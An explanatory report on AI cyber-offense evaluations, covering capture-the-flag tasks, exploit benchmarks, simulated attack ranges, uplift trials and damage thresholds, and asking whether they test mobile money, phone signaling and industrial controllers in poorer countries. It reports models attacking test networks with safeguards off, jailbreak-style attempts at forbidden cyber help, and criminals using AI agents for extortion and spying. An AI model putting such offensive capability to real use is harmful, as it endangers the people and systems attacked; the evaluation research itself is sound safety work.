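# Do AI cyber-offense evaluations cover the infrastructure of poorer countries?

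## What AI cyber-offense evaluations measure

An AI cyber-offense evaluation tests how much an AI model could help someone attack computer systems, or how far the model could get in an attack by itself. It is a type of dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether a model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers and governments run these tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, both before and after release. In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and published the results as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to test them for systemic risks, as CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown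 University, explains.

### From a feared attack to a score

An evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes a feared attack, including who the attacker is, what skills and tools they have, which weaknesses they could use, and how much damage would follow. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, firms begin with the worst plausible outcomes, sometimes basing these on a past disaster such as the NotPetya malware attack of 2017. They break the attack into the stages an attacker has to get through, then look for bottlenecks, the stages that stop most would-be attackers today, because help from a model would matter most there.

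Evaluators can't let a model attack a working hospital or power company, so they choose tasks to stand in for the attack. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations as tests that work back from identified risk pathways, so they include no task for a pathway that nobody has identified. Even for an identified pathway, the evaluator still has to pick particular software on particular machines.

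The model usually attempts the exercises as an agent, meaning that a surrounding program lets it issue commands, read the output and try again. The results depend a good deal on how developers equip and prompt their agents. They do this in different ways, which the Frontier Model Forum gives as a reason why their results are hard to compare. Results also depend on how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the model may use. For *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI let Anthropic's model use up to 100 million tokens on its longest exercises, and performance was still improving at that limit. A score is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum for what a patient attacker with money could achieve using the model.

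The score is usually either the share of attempts that succeeded or the average number of steps completed. The developer considers it alongside other evidence to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold set in advance. The Forum says most of these thresholds come in two versions, one for a model that lets people with little training carry out sophisticated attacks and one for a model that can carry out a whole attack with no human involved. Developers and lawmakers differ on how much harm counts as severe. No single test settles whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the Forum concedes that no one in the field yet knows which combination of evidence would.

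OpenAI recently used evaluation results to inform safeguards for GPT-6 Astra. The model's early results were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the company's "Critical" level. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI also put more work into refusals. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI applies a stricter limit to accounts it judges higher-risk.

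### The test formats

The cheapest evaluations to run are sets of multiple-choice or open-ended questions about cyber attack and defense. They run automatically and give every model the same questions, which makes them useful for comparing models. They test what a model knows, but not whether it can use that knowledge. The scores also mean little once the questions have leaked into training data or most models answer nearly all of them correctly.

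In a capture-the-flag task, the model must find and exploit a deliberately planted weakness, then retrieve a hidden piece of text to prove it succeeded. AISI's set has 95 of these tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). A pass is good evidence of one particular skill but weaker evidence about real attacks, because the setup reveals in advance that there is a weakness to find and what success looks like. Some solutions are also public, so they may have been in the model's training data.

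Other tasks give the model a known vulnerability and ask for a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. One benchmark in the joint assessment that NIST published does this. Harder tasks ask the model to find flaws that nobody has reported yet, known as zero-days. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models, describes a suite that tests for zero-days in real software and hardware, alongside narrower exercises and longer scenarios. The targets in such tests are about as realistic as they can be, but the results cover only the products the evaluator picked.

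Other evaluations use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can safely attempt an attack of many steps. For AISI's ranges, experts arrange machines, services and weaknesses into a chain, and the model starts with access to the network. Unlike short puzzles, ranges can show whether a model can keep following a plan over dozens of steps. But the reason for a failure may be unclear. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that AISI's tests cannot distinguish a lack of hacking skill from an inability to sustain a long plan.

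Success on a cyber range also needs careful interpretation. AISI described its earlier ranges as small, undefended enterprise networks, where models faced no consequences for setting off alarms. The newest range is harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that two OpenAI models broke through stronger security controls in every completed run, on a network where the builders had not deliberately planted a way in. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so an ordinary user would not get the same performance. The target was still a simulated enterprise network, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

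### Uplift and autonomous capability

Capture-the-flag tasks, exploit tasks and cyber ranges mostly measure autonomous capability, which is what a model can do without a skilled person directing it. Uplift, by contrast, is how much better attackers do with a model than with the tools they had before. Measuring it requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

In a hypothetical evaluation, 200 novices attempt the same attack exercises. Half may use the model, and the other half have a search engine and the usual free tools. Of the 100 with the model, 30 succeed, compared with 12 of the 100 without it. The uplift is 30% minus 12%, or 18 percentage points. With groups of that size, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 7 to 29 points, so the model very probably helped, but the size of the effect is rather uncertain.

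Suppose all the exercises ran on office computers and web servers. The 18 points then measure the uplift only for novices attacking those systems. The exercises didn't include a mobile-money platform or the controller of a water pump, where the uplift might be 2 points or 40. Recruiting ten times as many novices would narrow the margin of error, but it still wouldn't measure the uplift on systems missing from the exercises.

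*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research organization RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants worked on three chains of exercises, half of them with AI tools. Most of the estimated gains from AI were too uncertain to distinguish from chance, and almost no one in either group finished the harder chains. On the easiest chain, novices with AI did 18 points better than those without it, and technical participants did 5 points better. Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals. The trial therefore measured help from models with their safeguards on, which is a lower bar than the one AISI sets on its ranges.

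A few months later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It solved each one in under an hour and all of them for less than $20, on prompts that contained no real security knowledge. The result was very different from the earlier study's, but the change can't be credited to newer models alone, because the human also did much less. Still, a low uplift figure from people using chatbots seems to be a poor guide to what an agent can do alone. For these exercises, a novice who can install the agent has nearly all of its ability, so there is little difference between what it can do alone and what it lets a novice do. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests need active defenders. Adding defenders would make the test networks more realistic but no more varied.

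### Coverage and transfer

Coverage is the share of relevant systems and kinds of attack that a set of tests examines. Nobody has a full list of the systems worth attacking, so this share can't be calculated, and people argue about coverage by pointing to gaps. Ireri and colleagues accept that tests will never reach every combination of model, system and circumstance, but they ask for tests that cover a larger and more representative part of those combinations.

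Transfer is the extent to which a result on one kind of system predicts the result on another. Thin coverage does little harm if transfer is strong, because a few well-chosen tests can represent the rest, but if transfer is weak, even results from many systems predict little about others. A model might do worse than its test results suggest on equipment that few public documents describe, and better where defenses are weak.

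Ireri and colleagues call much the same problem portability, and argue that results from well-resourced settings may not hold in African ones. They worry mainly about AI systems used within fragile services, such as a decision tool in a clinic, rather than outsiders using AI to attack those services, but some of their evidence is relevant to both. Fewer than half of Africans get electricity that works all or most of the time, and where services depend on one another, a failure in one can spread. This evidence helps show how severe a successful attack would be. It doesn't show whether a model could carry one out, which is what most cyber evaluations score.

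### Three systems and one question

Mobile money is an account that customers hold with a phone company or its partner and use by phone, often without a bank account. Customers with basic phones reach it through USSD, the text menus that open when they dial a short code.

Signaling is the exchange of messages that phone networks use to locate subscribers and route calls and texts. SS7 is the older system, and Diameter is its 4G successor.

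An industrial controller is a small computer that runs physical equipment such as pumps or breakers. The most common type is the programmable logic controller (PLC).

Rich countries also use mobile money, phone-network signaling and industrial controllers, but poorer countries depend on them more and have fewer alternatives. Sub-Saharan Africa has 1.1 billion mobile-money accounts, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Africa’s digital boom faces a growing cyber threat* (2026), while only 38% of Africans are online, compared with 68% of people worldwide. ICTworks, a site about technology in development work, notes that health payments, government transfers and farm trade all run through mobile money. AFI (2026), an alliance of central banks and financial regulators, warns that the growth of these services has also greatly increased exposure to cyberattack. People without internet access call, text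 and make many of their payments over the ordinary phone network, so they depend on its signaling. Cost probably explains the dependence on old controllers, since the equipment can run for decades and a water or power utility with a small budget has good reason to keep a unit that still works.

"Poorer countries" means those that the World Bank classes as low-income or lower-middle-income. The bank classifies 218 economies every July by national income per person, and its *Who moves up and why* (2026) describes the latest changes. Viet Nam, the Philippines, Sri Lanka, Jordan and Micronesia have just moved up to upper-middle income, so the definition no longer covers them. It still covers Togo, which rose from low to lower-middle income. Jordan moved up mainly because its statisticians remeasured the economy, which suggests that income class is a weak indicator of the state of a country's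 phone network. African figures are an imperfect stand-in for the group, which includes India and excludes the better-off African states.

Evaluators can test each of the three systems directly, through a reasonable proxy, or not at all. A test is direct if the model works on the system itself or on a faithful replica. A test uses a reasonable proxy if the model works on something else that shares the features an attack would depend on, and if somebody has given evidence, or at least an argument, for the similarity. For example, a simulated office network at a phone company would be a reasonable proxy for the company's office computers but would not test its signaling.

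A test's name does not establish what it measured. One of AISI's ranges focuses on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment, but in the institute's first tests Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range. AISI rightly did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, and a later version of the model finished the range. "Not tested" can only mean that no test is public, because developers and governments may have unreleased results.

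## How threat models and damage thresholds decide what is tested

Evaluators can test for only a small share of possible attacks. They choose these largely from records of past attacks and a judgment about how much harm counts as severe. Either could tilt testing away from poorer countries, where attacks may go unrecorded and losses look small in dollars.

### From recorded attacks to test tasks

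Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of one way to choose what to test. It argues that the main danger of AI in hacking is that it could make attacks drastically cheaper. Finding an unknown flaw can take an expert months, so the most complex attacks have been limited to well-funded groups. To track whether AI is changing this, the DeepMind team borrowed an idea from inflation statistics, which follow the price of a basket of typical purchases. The team wanted a basket of typical cyberattacks so that it could estimate how much cheaper a model makes them.

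To choose which kinds of attack to include, the researchers analyzed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, recorded by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. Many were modest, such as a request for help making a scam email more persuasive. The researchers also used breach records from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, and a list of major incidents from CSIS, a Washington think tank. They kept seven kinds of attack that were common, did serious damage and looked likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service (making a service unavailable, often by flooding it with traffic), interception of messages between two parties, two kinds of attack on websites, and attacks through zero-days.

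The team then looked for bottlenecks by estimating which stages of an attack, from scouting the target to the final theft or sabotage, require the most time, effort and knowledge. They used Mandiant's timelines of real breaches and experts' judgments of how demanding each stage was in past attacks. Suppose an attack has three stages that take 10, 200 and 15 hours. A model that halves the first stage saves 5 of the 225 hours, or about 2%, while a model that halves the second saves 100 hours, or 44%. Testing the second stage therefore gives much better evidence of whether AI will make the attack more common.

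Finally, the team picked 50 unpublished challenges from the security firm Pattern Labs to test the skills needed at the bottlenecks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from early 2025, solved 11 of them.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that earlier evaluations concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and often neglected other stages of an attack, such as avoiding detection. Their framework covers more of these stages. It has no comparable step for covering more kinds of system, because its seven categories are defined by technique rather than by target. For example, Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges through their industrial controllers, appears as an example of a zero-day attack, but an evaluator could fill that category entirely with tests on office software.

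### Whose incidents enter the records

The attack basket may be a poor guide to attacks on poorer countries, just as a price index built from what Londoners buy would be a poor guide to the cost of living in rural Kenya. The AI misuse data cover attackers from more than 20 countries, but that number doesn't show where their victims were. The data also include only attackers who used Google's AI and were noticed. Mandiant's records come from responding to breaches, monitoring networks and researching attackers, so a company that can't afford outside investigators, or never discovers the breach, is probably less likely to appear in them.

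The examples that Rodriguez and colleagues give for their seven categories also have mostly Western targets. They include attacks on the US Democratic National Committee, the American mortgage lender LoanDepot, the code-hosting site GitHub and the British phone company TalkTalk. NotPetya, which struck Ukraine first, and Stuxnet, which hit Iran, are exceptions. None of the examples is an attack on mobile money.

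More recent data are selected in a similar way. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned from its Claude models over one year for malicious cyber activity. The accounts were chosen from a larger number because their files held enough detail to classify what the attackers did. The data omit attacks that people carry out with freely downloadable models on their own computers, because Anthropic has no record of that use.

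Developers also draw on some of the same sources. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends Mandiant's annual report and a well-known list of the most critical weaknesses in web applications as inputs to threat models. A gap in those sources could therefore affect several companies' threat models.

Ireri and colleagues compare this kind of problem to the malaria campaign that the World Health Organization led from 1955, which used much the same strategy everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where health systems were weaker and far more people were exposed. They conclude that a threat model has to describe the danger, the weakness that lets it do harm, and the people and systems exposed to it. In a cyberattack, the same attacker may use the same AI model against any country, but the weaknesses and the people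 and systems exposed differ from country to country.

But if a country has few recorded incidents, that doesn't prove that attacks there went unnoticed. Attackers may have preferred richer victims, and the datasets can't show which explanation is right.

### How much harm counts as severe

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But its cyber thresholds describe what a model can do and contain no dollar figure. A model reaches the "High" level if it removes an obstacle that keeps attackers from operating at larger scale. It could do this by running whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws unaided, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack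 on well-defended targets when given only a goal.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) bars the company from releasing a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development. These rules applied in August 2026, when OpenAI disclosed its concern about Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that later that month the company held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI also began rewriting the framework, so the wording of the two levels may change.

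Anthropic no longer defines "catastrophic risk" with a number, though older accounts, including that of Ireri and colleagues, credit it with a definition much like OpenAI's. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, uses the term in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. The policy's table of capability thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic covers those in a separate, less well-known document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California's law and which sorts cyber capabilities into tiers. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the tiers take account of how new, persistent and automated an attack is.

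Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is the vaguest of the three. As the Forum recorded it in January 2026, a model crosses the threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", which is not defined in dollars or deaths. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, added another type of level, the "tracked capability level", in certain domains (Google DeepMind, 2025).

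Legislators have set much lower thresholds. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Ireri and colleagues report that the threshold in New York's RAISE Act is 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion. New York amended the act after its legislature first passed it, so the final casualty figure may differ.

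### Measuring losses against the size of an economy

All the dollar thresholds above are the same for every country. Ireri and colleagues object that a loss one country can survive can ruin another. They propose that evaluators working on African risks count economic loss as critical once it reaches 5% of the affected country's annual GDP. Their casualty threshold is close to the companies', at thousands of deaths or grave injuries over some months, but they would also count hundreds within weeks.

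Ireri and colleagues' main example is a disaster that costs $200 billion. That is about 6% of the UK's annual GDP of about $3.6 trillion. The UK could spend its $175 billion of reserves and borrow the remaining $25 billion, and insurers would pay for a good part of the damage. The same loss is about 150% of Kenya's annual GDP of about $130 billion, and Kenya's $10 billion of reserves would cover 5% of it. Ireri and colleagues expect that Kenya would need an international bailout lasting decades.

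The table extends their figures to São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy, and to the $1 billion threshold in the two state laws.

| | UK | Kenya | São Tomé and Príncipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP | $3.6 trillion | $130 billion | $822 million |
| 5% of GDP | $180 billion | $6.5 billion | $41 million |
| $200 billion as a share of GDP | 6% | about 150% | about 24,000% |
| $1 billion as a share of GDP | 0.03% | 0.8% | about 120% |

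For the UK, the 5% rule gives a threshold of $180 billion, close to the one OpenAI already uses. "Hundreds of billions" is therefore already a proportional threshold for a large, rich economy, and the proposal would give smaller economies one of the same relative size. An attack confined to Kenya could not plausibly do $200 billion of damage, because the country produces less than that in a year. Reaching $200 billion would take losses of $6.5 billion in each of about 31 countries of Kenya's size.

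The proposed threshold of 5% of GDP is lower than the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53 only for economies smaller than $20 billion. In São Tomé and Príncipe, an attack would have to cause damage worth more than a year's GDP to reach California's figure. In economies larger than $20 billion, California's threshold is lower, so an attack that caused $2 billion in property damage in Kenya would count under SB 53 but not under the 5% rule.

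The type of loss matters as well as the amount. SB 53 counts property damage and loss, while Ireri and colleagues count economic loss in general. If a payment system stopped for two weeks, most of the loss would be trade that never took place, and it isn't clear how much of that a court would treat as lost property.

### Do the thresholds steer the tests?

Threat models and damage thresholds arguably decide what is tested, because developers work backward from the worst outcomes. If an outcome must cost hundreds of billions of dollars to qualify, only attacks on large economies or on software used worldwide can qualify on cost. Developers would then write their threat scenarios about those attacks and build their tasks from the same software, and they would not write a scenario about a $6.5 billion loss in Kenya.

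The wording of companies' thresholds provides some evidence for this. The Forum lists Meta's thresholds as concerning a corporate network protected by best practices, popular software that follows security best practices, and large-scale fraud. Several other companies' thresholds also require success against "hardened" or well-protected targets. Jackson and colleagues list one clear exception, the Abu Dhabi company G42, whose threshold covers attacks on "unsecured or secured targets".

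Developers focus on hardened targets because they want to know when AI makes possible an attack that defenses used to stop, and that change would be easiest to see where defenses are strong. Dollar amounts have little to do with this focus. Developers may also assume that the ability to beat strong defenses transfers to weak ones. Ireri and colleagues themselves apply the label "severe AI risk" only where the harm would not have happened without frontier AI. This would exclude some attacks on poorly defended systems, because criminals can already carry them out.

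DeepMind's basket also fits the argument poorly. A damage threshold of hundreds of billions would probably have excluded its two kinds of website attack, whose examples include the breaches at TalkTalk and at Heartland, a payment processor. Neither breach caused losses anywhere near that sum. Rodriguez and colleagues selected attacks for severity, but also for how often they occur and how much AI might help. Incident records seem to have shaped these tests more than any damage threshold did.

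Another reason for doubt is that many thresholds are only loosely connected to any test. Jackson and colleagues find that industry thresholds are typically not based on specific threat models, and that many rest on capability benchmarks alone. If nobody has worked out which test result corresponds to $200 billion of damage, replacing that figure with $6.5 billion won't automatically change any task.

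The most direct objection to the 5% rule is that a capability test may be the same whatever the threshold. A model that breaks into a simulated bank in 60% of attempts scores 60% whether the evaluator has Kenya or the UK in mind. But the threshold can change how the evaluator interprets that score. An evaluator might judge that a break-in at a single bank could never cost $200 billion, but could cost a small economy 5% of its GDP. The 60% score would then be alarming under the 5% rule, but reassuring under a $200 billion threshold. A lower threshold would also give developers a reason to write scenarios they now leave out, and those scenarios might call for new tasks. The objection therefore holds for existing tests but is weaker for tests that nobody has built yet.

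Proportional thresholds could also multiply the work, because each of the World Bank's 218 economies would have its own figure, in some cases a very low one. A $50 million bank theft would be about 6% of GDP in São Tomé and Príncipe and 0.04% in Kenya, so a developer that took the rule literally would have to treat a fairly ordinary bank robbery as a critical harm in the first country and ignore it in the second. Ireri and colleagues admit that the exact level is debatable and expect to adjust it. Developers might not need a separate test for each country, however. Where many countries depend on the same type of system, one test could inform the judgment for all of them, and only the damage would have to be estimated country by country.

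The proposal is harder to justify for deaths, because existing thresholds already count them equally. An attack on a water supply that killed 2,000 people would meet OpenAI's definition in Malawi just as it would in Canada. California's threshold of 50 deaths is far stricter than the thousands that Ireri and colleagues suggest. Poorer countries therefore don't need a new threshold for attacks that kill people directly, but there is a gap for attacks whose main effect is financial. These attacks can also kill, when a family can't pay for treatment or a clinic can't buy fuel, but such deaths come later and are difficult to attribute to the attack.

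### What a capability score leaves out

Even a well-chosen test with a sensible threshold measures only part of a risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that risk assessment normally has three parts: identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating its consequences. A capability score helps identify the hazard and, in part, estimate its frequency. It doesn't measure how much harm attackers would do with the AI tool or whether they will adopt it, which depends on whether it saves them money, lets them reach more victims, requires little skill and gets past defenses.

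Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Researchers had shown that language models write convincing scam emails, but the FBI's complaint center recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. An industry group that tracks phishing saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that had given away free web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the work of writing emails was probably never what limited phishing. They allow that slow adoption could also explain the figures.

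Their evidence is dated, because it comes from a time when attackers mostly used AI as a writing and coding assistant. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to extort 17 organizations within a month. They also describe a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. The idea that attackers are ignoring AI is no longer plausible. Their logical point still holds, because an evaluator still can't work out from a score how many attacks to expect or what each would cost.

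In a hypothetical example, a model succeeds in 40% of attempts against a payment system used in two countries. In the richer country, with a GDP of $4 trillion, criminals make 100 attempts a year and each success costs $10 million, for a total of $400 million. In the poorer one, with a GDP of $40 billion, they make 20 attempts and each success costs $5 million, for a total of $40 million. The model's capability score is the same in both cases. The richer country loses ten times as much in dollars, but the poorer country loses ten times as much relative to its GDP (0.1% compared with 0.01%).

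Jackson and colleagues propose combining such estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that analysts can update as evidence arrives. Some of the probabilities would come from test scores and the rest from data on attackers, defenses and losses. An evaluator could then keep the test score and replace the British figures for attempts and losses with Kenyan ones, if somebody in Kenya had recorded them and the test was a fair guide to the Kenyan system.

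## Which systems the main evaluations run on

Whether a test score applies to a Kenyan payment system depends first on what the model attacked in the test. In the main public evaluations, models mostly attack simulated company networks, web applications and widely used open-source programs. A few evaluations use real phones and routers.

### Simulated company networks

AISI's best-known cyber range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network. The model has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 14 hours. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens per run, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 9.8.

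The best single run completed 22 steps, or 69% of the chain. Those steps account for only about six of the expert's 14 hours (43%), so the later steps take longer. Counting steps therefore overstates how close a model that stalls late is to finishing.

AISI also varied the number of tokens that each model could use. Performance rose log-linearly with this budget, which means that each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau. As an illustration, take a model that averages 9.8 steps on 10 million tokens and gets the full 59% gain, which brings it to 15.6 steps on 100 million. Its average follows the formula

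steps = 9.8 + 5.8 × log₁₀(tokens ÷ 10 million).

Doubling the budget to 20 million tokens adds about 1.7 steps, and doubling it again adds another 1.7. AISI's comparison stops at 100 million tokens, but if the trend continued to a billion, the model would reach about 21 steps. These gains require more money but no extra skill from the person running the model.

None of the seven models finished the range, "The Last Ones". In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. GPT-5.5 was the second, with 2 successes in 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives AISI's figures from May as 6 of 10 for Mythos Preview and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, because the 95% confidence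 intervals overlap (about 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview and 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5). Still, models had gone from completing 1.7 steps to completing the whole chain in under two years. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have since beaten AISI's newest and harder range, so "The Last Ones" is probably no longer hard enough to distinguish the best models.

AISI's ranges are private, so outsiders can't rerun its tests. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents an open alternative built at Fudan University in China. Half of it covers post-exploitation, which is what an attacker does after getting a foothold in a network. This half consists of eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, some of them guarded by antivirus software or mixed with decoys that reveal an intruder. The researchers tested six AI systems. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, did best,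 completing 31.7% of the tasks, or 46.3% with more concrete hints. The systems often failed partway through a chain of attack steps, and they also set off decoys.

Liu, Dai and colleagues made "modern infrastructure coverage" one of the design principles for these networks. They included company wikis, AI applications and the pipelines that programmers use to build and release software, because attackers commonly encounter them. This is sensible for a benchmark about large companies, but it shifts the focus away from the aging equipment that many poorer countries rely on.

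Another Chinese group, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, runs the PACEbench benchmark. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes its expansion to 32 environments in four scenarios, which test whether a model can take an attack from the first survey of a target to the final action. The evaluation ended on January 31, 2026, so it predates every model known to have finished "The Last Ones".

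Irregular's CyScenarioBench also consists of long, multi-stage attacks in which the model has to plan, adapt and recover from mistakes. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of ten long scenarios at least once. It succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular does not name the systems in these scenarios.

### Puzzles, browsers and open-source programs

AISI's 95 narrow tasks cover web exploitation, cryptography, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code). Digital Watch reports average pass rates on the expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

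AISI also uses narrow tasks to estimate a "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon at 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat this trend. According to Help Net Security, they succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks, so AISI has little room to measure further progress with the same set. A time horizon also doesn't measure the variety of systems a model can attack, since a model could double its horizon on web puzzles without ever being tested on a phone exchange.

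The other half of AgentCyberRange tests attacks on websites, using 110 vulnerabilities of 17 types in 15 real web applications. The model has only the access that a stranger on the internet would have. GPT-5.5 found and exploited 16.1% of the vulnerabilities, and 33.0% when it received more concrete hints, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in finding them. Liu, Dai and colleagues also report that the AI systems found real flaws the benchmark did not include, including a previously unknown one in the popular program ComfyUI.

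*ExploitGym* is larger and tests a single stage, writing the exploit. Its 898 tasks come from real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, 185 in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The model receives the source code and an input that triggers the flaw, and must write an exploit that runs unauthorized code and retrieves a secret. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) lists the best results as 157 tasks (17%) for Mythos Preview and 120 (13%) for GPT-5.5.

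Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym but slightly behind it on AISI's expert tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes some of the confusion about the two models to older benchmarks on which both scored close to the maximum. Two tests on mainstream software can rank the same models differently, so neither should be read as a measure of hacking ability in general.

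ExploitGym is also one of four capability tests in Claude Mythos 5.1's system card (Anthropic's report on its safety testing). Mythos 5.1 is the same model as the public Claude Fable 5.1, without some of the safeguards. Fable's safeguards pass most cyber requests to an older model, so Anthropic publishes the results for Mythos with safeguards off. Anthropic upgraded both versions on November 9, so these results are for a recent model but not the current one (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

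ExploitBench, another of the four tests, uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8. It awards credit for 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control of what the program runs. Mythos 5.1 took full control in 222 of 410 runs. In a test on an older version of the Firefox browser, it wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. The evaluators had removed some of the browser's protections, including the sandbox that normally confines an attacker, so these exploits would not be enough to take over an ordinary user's browser.

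The last of the four tests draws on OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously checks widely used open-source programs for faults. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 about 830 entry points into 228 projects, with no clues about where the flaws were. The model found at least a minor flaw in 78.7% of trials, about the same rate as its predecessor. It reached the highest grade, control over what the program does next, on only 17 targets.

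These four tests overlap heavily. All of ExploitBench's tasks come from V8, as do a fifth of the 869 tasks in the version of ExploitGym that Anthropic used. Anthropic's own test uses OSS-Fuzz projects, which also supply most of the ordinary programs in ExploitGym. Good scores on all four tests are therefore weaker evidence of general ability than good scores on four unrelated systems would be. Yet Anthropic draws a general conclusion, placing Mythos 5.1 in the lower of two cyber risk tiers whose definitions are not limited to browsers or Linux. The lower tier is for models that give meaningful help with known techniques but still need people to complete large operations. The higher tier is for models that can run whole operations alone and develop new methods of attack.

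### Real devices and services

Irregular has gone furthest in making its targets realistic. Its FrontierCyber suite tests models on physical phones, routers, hosted services, and databases such as PostgreSQL and MongoDB. *FrontierCyber* reports that the company plants no vulnerabilities and gives no hints about where to look. Every run starts from the same setup and has the same goal, such as reading a protected file, so the company can compare models even though each may break in differently.

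GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular broke the results down by difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, though this could be chance. Irregular predicts difficulty before any model runs, using features such as how exposed the code is and how much scrutiny it has already had, and warns that any single prediction may be wrong. If specialists with the system in front of them can't reliably predict how hard it will be for a model, nobody should be confident in predictions about systems that no evaluator has set up.

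One flaw Astra discovered on a modern phone let an app with permission only to read text messages also change or delete them. The flaw was in the phone's own software, so finding it did not test signaling, and the challenges on routers don't test it either. Irregular plans to add embedded systems, the small computers built into other equipment, a category that could eventually include industrial controllers.

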